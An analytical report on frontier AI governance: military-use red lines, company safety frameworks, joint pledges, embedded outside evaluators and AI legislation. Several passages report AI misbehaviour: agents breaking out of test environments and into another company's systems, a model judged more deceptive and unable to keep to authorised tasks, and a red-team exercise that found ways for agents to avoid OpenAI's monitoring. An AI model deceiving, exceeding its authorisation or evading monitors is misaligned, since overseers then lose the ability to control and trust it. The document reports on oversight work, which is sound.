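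The argument about foreign adversaries is more serious, and Amodei accepts part of it. If China fields fully autonomous weapons that react faster than people can, a country without them might lose. That risk would justify research and perhaps, one day, deployment, so he does not rule such weapons out permanently. But a weapon that hits the wrong targets gives little advantage, so the risk does not justify deploying an unreliable one early.

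The argument fails almost completely for domestic surveillance, because China's monitoring of its own citizens does not give it a military advantage that the United States could cancel by monitoring Americans.

### Critics who think the red lines are too narrow

Anthropic's two exclusions leave much military work open, and some critics object to that. One non-American reader, commenting on a copy of Anthropic's statement, asked whether the company thinks mass surveillance of non-Americans is fine. The argument behind the question is that if mass surveillance is wrong because it threatens basic liberties, and foreigners have those liberties too, then a limit that protects only Americans is arbitrary.

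The best defence of the narrow limit is that a government has far more power over its own people than over foreigners. It can arrest, tax and prosecute them, and it can use surveillance to stay in office. Foreign intelligence is also a normal function of states, and it can prevent wars. These arguments justify treating domestic and foreign surveillance differently, but they don't justify setting no limit on surveillance of foreign civilians. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country, so a broader commercial limit is at least possible.

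Other critics worry about targeting support and partly autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit does not cover a system in which a person approves hundreds of suggestions a day, although that person may contribute very little. CEPA says the human role may shrink from judgment to oversight, and then to handling exceptions, as systems become more reliable. A rule that merely requires a human to be present does not keep lethal decisions under human control.

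Amodei replies that partly autonomous weapons, like those Ukraine uses, are vital to the defence of democracy. Few people who want Ukraine to survive would take these weapons away, and a blanket ban on targeting support would also remove tools that could help planners avoid harming civilians. But the critics are right that the quality of human review matters more than whether it takes place.

A developer usually cannot observe how the military reviews AI targeting recommendations, so it is badly placed to enforce the quality of that review. Congress or the Pentagon could require minimum review times, logs and audits, and could punish people who ignore them. The case for public rules is therefore stronger for targeting support than for uses a developer wants to prohibit outright, since a company can at least write a prohibition into a contract.

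### Staff pressure in 2026

Employees have pushed the companies towards stricter limits, with mixed success. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket shows that OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March 2026, four days after the company sued. The brief did not commit their employers to anything.

The largest protest within one company came in April, when news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Nolan reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal and that, according to an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher, about a thousand had signed by early May. Alex Turner, also of DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

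The anonymous researcher's objections overlap with Amodei's. The researcher said that Google's models are general-purpose and that nobody has specifically trained or evaluated them for weapons or surveillance. Current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but contracts signed now set a precedent for later models that may be small and fast enough.

Staff protest seems to have achieved more at OpenAI, where at least one senior employee resigned over the February agreement. When Altman reopened the terms, he apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Customers were also protesting, so the change cannot be credited to staff alone.

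In 2018, by contrast, Google's employees had forced the company to give up Project Maven. Nolan's reporting suggests several reasons why they had less leverage this time:

- Layoffs and cost-cutting have made workers easier to replace and harder to organise. Some companies also hope that AI will do part of their engineers' work.
- Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, according to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over that project.
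- Many employees did not know about the 2026 agreement, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one.
- Competitors had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had shown with Anthropic what a refusal could cost.

The last reason may matter most. In 2018 Google lost little by giving up one small contract. A company that refused in 2026 had to consider whether the government would try to cut it off from other customers as well. The DeepMind researcher had settled for a smaller aim and hoped employees could use their remaining leverage to make Google more open about its military work.

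## How self-regulation by developers works and how well it has been kept

Frontier developers set rules for their own conduct, such as what they test for and when they hold a model back, in addition to the red lines and contracts that limit what customers do with a model. A few laws now require some developers to publish such rules, but the companies still write them and can usually change them without anyone else's consent. Some rules come from a single company and others from joint pledges. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside assessors work inside their laboratories.

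### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

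The frameworks cover catastrophic risks but not ordinary military use, which Anthropic addresses in its usage policy. All three companies still use capability thresholds, but they differ in what happens when a model crosses one.

#### Anthropic: automated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and one for AI that automates research. The research threshold is no longer remote. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a November report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly.

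Anthropic treats the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its previous pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If normal progress made training 9 times more effective each year, doubled progress would make it 81 times more effective, because the gains multiply.

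Anthropic's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

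Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to get an outside review if its public report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. It also activates some commitments that depend on what competitors do, but it does not automatically stop training. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should meet a much higher standard at this point, which is to make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. But it says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

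The threshold is hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of it, but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). In July the company specified that constant or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend may continue without accelerating. That is a fair point about runaway progress, but the rule means that AI could do most of a laboratory's research without the laboratory crossing this part of the threshold.

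#### OpenAI: cyberattacks

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, because a dangerous enough model could do harm before it is released.

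After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

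OpenAI continued some work on Astra but paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level.

This is a good example of a framework leading a company to act before release, but OpenAI had to work out part of its response as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that when the company revised the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do about Critical models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again by mid-August 2026, and puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. It makes sense to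 revise the rules when a model first reaches a threshold, because the company learns a lot then, but that is also when it has the strongest commercial reason to make them easier to meet.

The decision also depends on the quality of the tests. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check one major model. Sources told the newspaper that many tests used earlier versions than the one the company released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

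#### Google DeepMind: early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests, then a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. It also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a category called "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

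According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the early warning for cyberattacks, but Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Google kept the model available and sped up its work on safeguards. An early warning gives a company time to prepare, but here too the company decides whether the warning is serious.

### How companies change their own rules

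At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026.

Some of the changes loosened the rules after Anthropic had struggled to meet them. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it began applying one of its security standards, it narrowed the list of attackers that the standard had to protect against, leaving out sophisticated insiders. Other changes made the rules stricter. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction.

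#### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have linked their safeguards to what competitors do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

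Anthropic has made two commitments that depend on its competitors. Both apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development or release until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that capability level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

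| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it requires | If rivals do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that automates research | A public risk assessment, with outside review if it is heavily redacted | No delay required, unless Anthropic is well ahead |
| OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | Safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it says so publicly |
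| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A review of the safety case before release | Adoption may depend on others (2025 text) |

#### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes a commitment to pause in the older versions of the policy. Anthropic removed the commitment when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

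Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve; Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

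Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This closely resembles an argument that Anthropic rejected in its dispute with the Pentagon, where it refused to allow two uses of Claude even though rivals might allow them. Anthropic published the new policy the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The two positions are compatible, because a developer loses much less influence over AI by refusing one use than by stopping its research. But they suggest that Anthropic's military red lines were firmer than its promise to pause.

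Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the rewrite in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A critic replying to the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional and could have written a conditional promise from the start. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers outside the company consider the change a broken commitment.

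Karnofsky is right about the text, and Anthropic changed it openly, before the situation it feared had arisen. That is better than ignoring the rule in a crisis. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are not pausing, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic withdrew the promise for that case, so other companies and governments have good reason to trust similar promises less.

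### Joint pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Several commitments were quite specific, such as testing models with outside experts before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Others, such as using AI to address society's biggest problems, were too vague to break.

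In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. It helps members develop common methods and share safety research and information about threats, but it does not inspect its members.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. A company can therefore keep this promise by changing its thresholds. Anthropic later removed a similar commitment from its own policy. xAI had only a draft framework ready for Paris and then missed its own deadline for the final version, as TechCrunch reported in May 2025.

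Government testing adds a check on the model by someone outside the company. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

| Pledge | Main promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
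|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, report limitations | Each company; outside researchers can score public evidence | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Share research and safety practices | No inspection | Pressure from other members |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework and stay below its thresholds | Each company, with some outside involvement | Bad publicity |
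| Government testing, 2026 | Early access to new models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No stated penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor the company hires | No stated penalty |

#### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI business signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, after AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

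*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor should also assess it. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

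The Accord's structure is sensible and similar to the way large companies check their accounts. Its main weakness is enforcement. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a breach, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but securities law sets the standards and punishes false accounts.

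The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord's text leaves open whether the measures could later become law.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

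- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, each "will aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

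The auditors have no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet all these deadlines before anyone has completed an audit. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves.

The task force could still put informal pressure on a company that falls behind. One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. The government is a major customer of several signatories and has already dealt harshly with a supplier it distrusted.

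### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to see most models only shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and testers who see only the finished model cannot tell whether the developer's own monitoring works. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

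Anthropic made the first large concession on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but unlike bank regulators, METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything.

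In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published fairly detailed accounts of their terms. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | What it can publish |
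|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own reports, with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; limited access to training, tests and internal use | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

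Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception in its models. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. They take no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

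Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish what it finds about that model. This restriction is serious because, if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will not see Transluce's evidence on them. OpenAI's safety and security committee, an independent board committee, will get the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee and publish a list of the access it requested but did not get.

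Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a different project, which examines whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

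OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company has legitimate reason to protect its trade secrets, and few firms in any industry let outsiders read staff messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the project does not meet Altman's pledge. This conclusion is fair, since one of the assessors says the same about its own access.

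Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve them. The policy requires a review if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted. Anthropic can also invite other reviews.

### How companies have scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, using a detailed scoring guide for the eight promises and public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

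The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and kept its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. But if a company publishes nothing about a promise, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept it.

The AI Safety Index assesses whether the companies' safety practices are good enough. The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, collects evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of independent experts then grades the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss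 of control.

The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and letter grades involve a lot of judgment. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite and the outside assessors. Still, the low marks do not contradict OpenAI's 83%, because a company that promised little can keep most of its promises and still be poorly prepared.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that self-regulation can change a company's behaviour is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

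The decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage against Anthropic and Google, which were releasing new models every few weeks, and no law required the company to wait. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests the tests delayed a product for safety reasons without stopping its progress, as a safety framework should.

But OpenAI made this decision two months after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and one such decision does not show that it would do the same under less scrutiny. The day after the Reuters report, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first such incidents, according to Basu. The reports suggest that the company became more cautious after a public failure.

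OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Reuters story, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a long-term aim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

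METR published two reviews in October 2026 that show what outsiders can find when a company gives them access.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards would have stopped them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

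The main reason for METR's reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. The review also shows that redactions can hide important evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish that conclusion.

For the other review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all.

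OpenAI has since fixed at least that gap. It says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its August announcement about Astra had already promised monitoring during training, so METR's test was probably not the only reason for the change. Neither review led to a penalty, and METR had no power to require changes. A company that wanted to avoid such findings could choose not to invite the reviewers back.

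### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees willing to tell them about problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

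OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Any company that trains frontier models needs such policies, because stolen or leaked technical details could help a rival or a hostile state, even if the employee who leaked them meant well.

The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

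Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, because staff may not know which conversations could get them fired.

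Clear rules would reduce that problem. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of the policy, and to let them raise safety concerns publicly even if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement. The company can revise this promise, and it does not settle what an employee may tell an outside evaluator. OpenAI has since agreed on procedures for conversations between its staff and the four assessors. But under Apollo's terms, an employee not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the team unless OpenAI knows about it.

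## What developers have supported and opposed in legislation

Frontier developers can rewrite their own safety rules, and most have said at some point that governments should regulate them too. In legislation, they have mostly accepted requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, which the largest developers had already promised to do. Most have resisted liability and any government power to stop a release, although several of their leaders began asking for stricter rules in autumn 2026.

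The table lists the main laws. Each one sets a threshold for the computation used to train a model, counted in total operations.

| Law | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | 10% of the cost of the training computation; 30% for a repeat | Vetoed in September 2024 |
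| SB 53, California | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers, defined much as in SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All such models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 |

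A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but up to $1 million per violation in California.

### OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft also endorsed licensing that month. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a time when governments were hurrying to respond to generative AI, before political opinion turned against regulation.

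OpenAI was asking for lighter rules in Europe at about the same time. TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained, that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. This was compatible with its support for licensing, because it wanted licences only for models much more powerful than those it was selling. But Altman later abandoned the idea of licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

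### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. He also pointed out that Congress had not acted.

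Google and Meta also wrote to oppose the bill. Meta's main concern was that the threat of liability for other people's misuse would discourage developers from releasing model weights. This was a serious objection, although Wiener had already narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made some of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. The letter probably helped the bill.

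Elon Musk was the only head of a frontier developer to say directly that California should probably pass SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers also supported the bill, including some whose employers did not.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the next bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

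### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI was moving too fast to wait for them. The bill made compulsory much of what Anthropic was already doing, so the company gave up little by endorsing it. However, Anthropic did accept that the state could fine it for breaking its own published framework.

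OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed California's ability to accept some federal rules in place of its own.

Meta called the final law a positive step. Google took no prominent position, but trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill. A company can oppose a law through such groups without putting its name to the campaign, so its silence does not reliably show what it wants.

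### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although Anthropic had no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made the bill considerably weaker and much closer to SB 53. When she signed it, both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support and asked Congress to pass a national law.

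Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

### The EU AI Act's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

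The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a clearer way to show that it complies. The law still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to convince the European Commission by other means that they comply.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the whole code. Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Weeks earlier, Mistral's chief executive had signed an open letter asking the EU to delay major parts of the act by two years.

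Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the act. xAI supported and signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and said the copyright rules were overreach. Its partial signature shows that xAI objected mainly to the rules on transparency and copyright and was willing to accept outside rules on catastrophic risk.

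### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers have a reasonable case for it, because 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and could contradict each other. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing rules of its own, developers face almost no AI-specific regulation.

#### The 2025 moratorium

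In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal action to override state laws on frontier AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban so that states would have to comply with it to get certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ban.

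Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times. He argued that ten years was far too long given the speed of AI progress, and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

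#### Pre-emption in exchange for federal rules

By 2026 the main proposals offered federal rules in return for pre-emption of state laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for regulation in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a Californian think tank, found that pre-emption was the blueprint's most fully specified part. OpenAI had largely left it to others to decide how to measure models, what thresholds to set and which organisations would do the assessments. A company does not have to design a whole regulatory system, but under this plan states could lose their powers before the federal system worked.

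Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, along with an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company wanted the government to test frontier models much as aviation regulators test aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

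That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, but states would lose much of their power over AI for three years. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier models.

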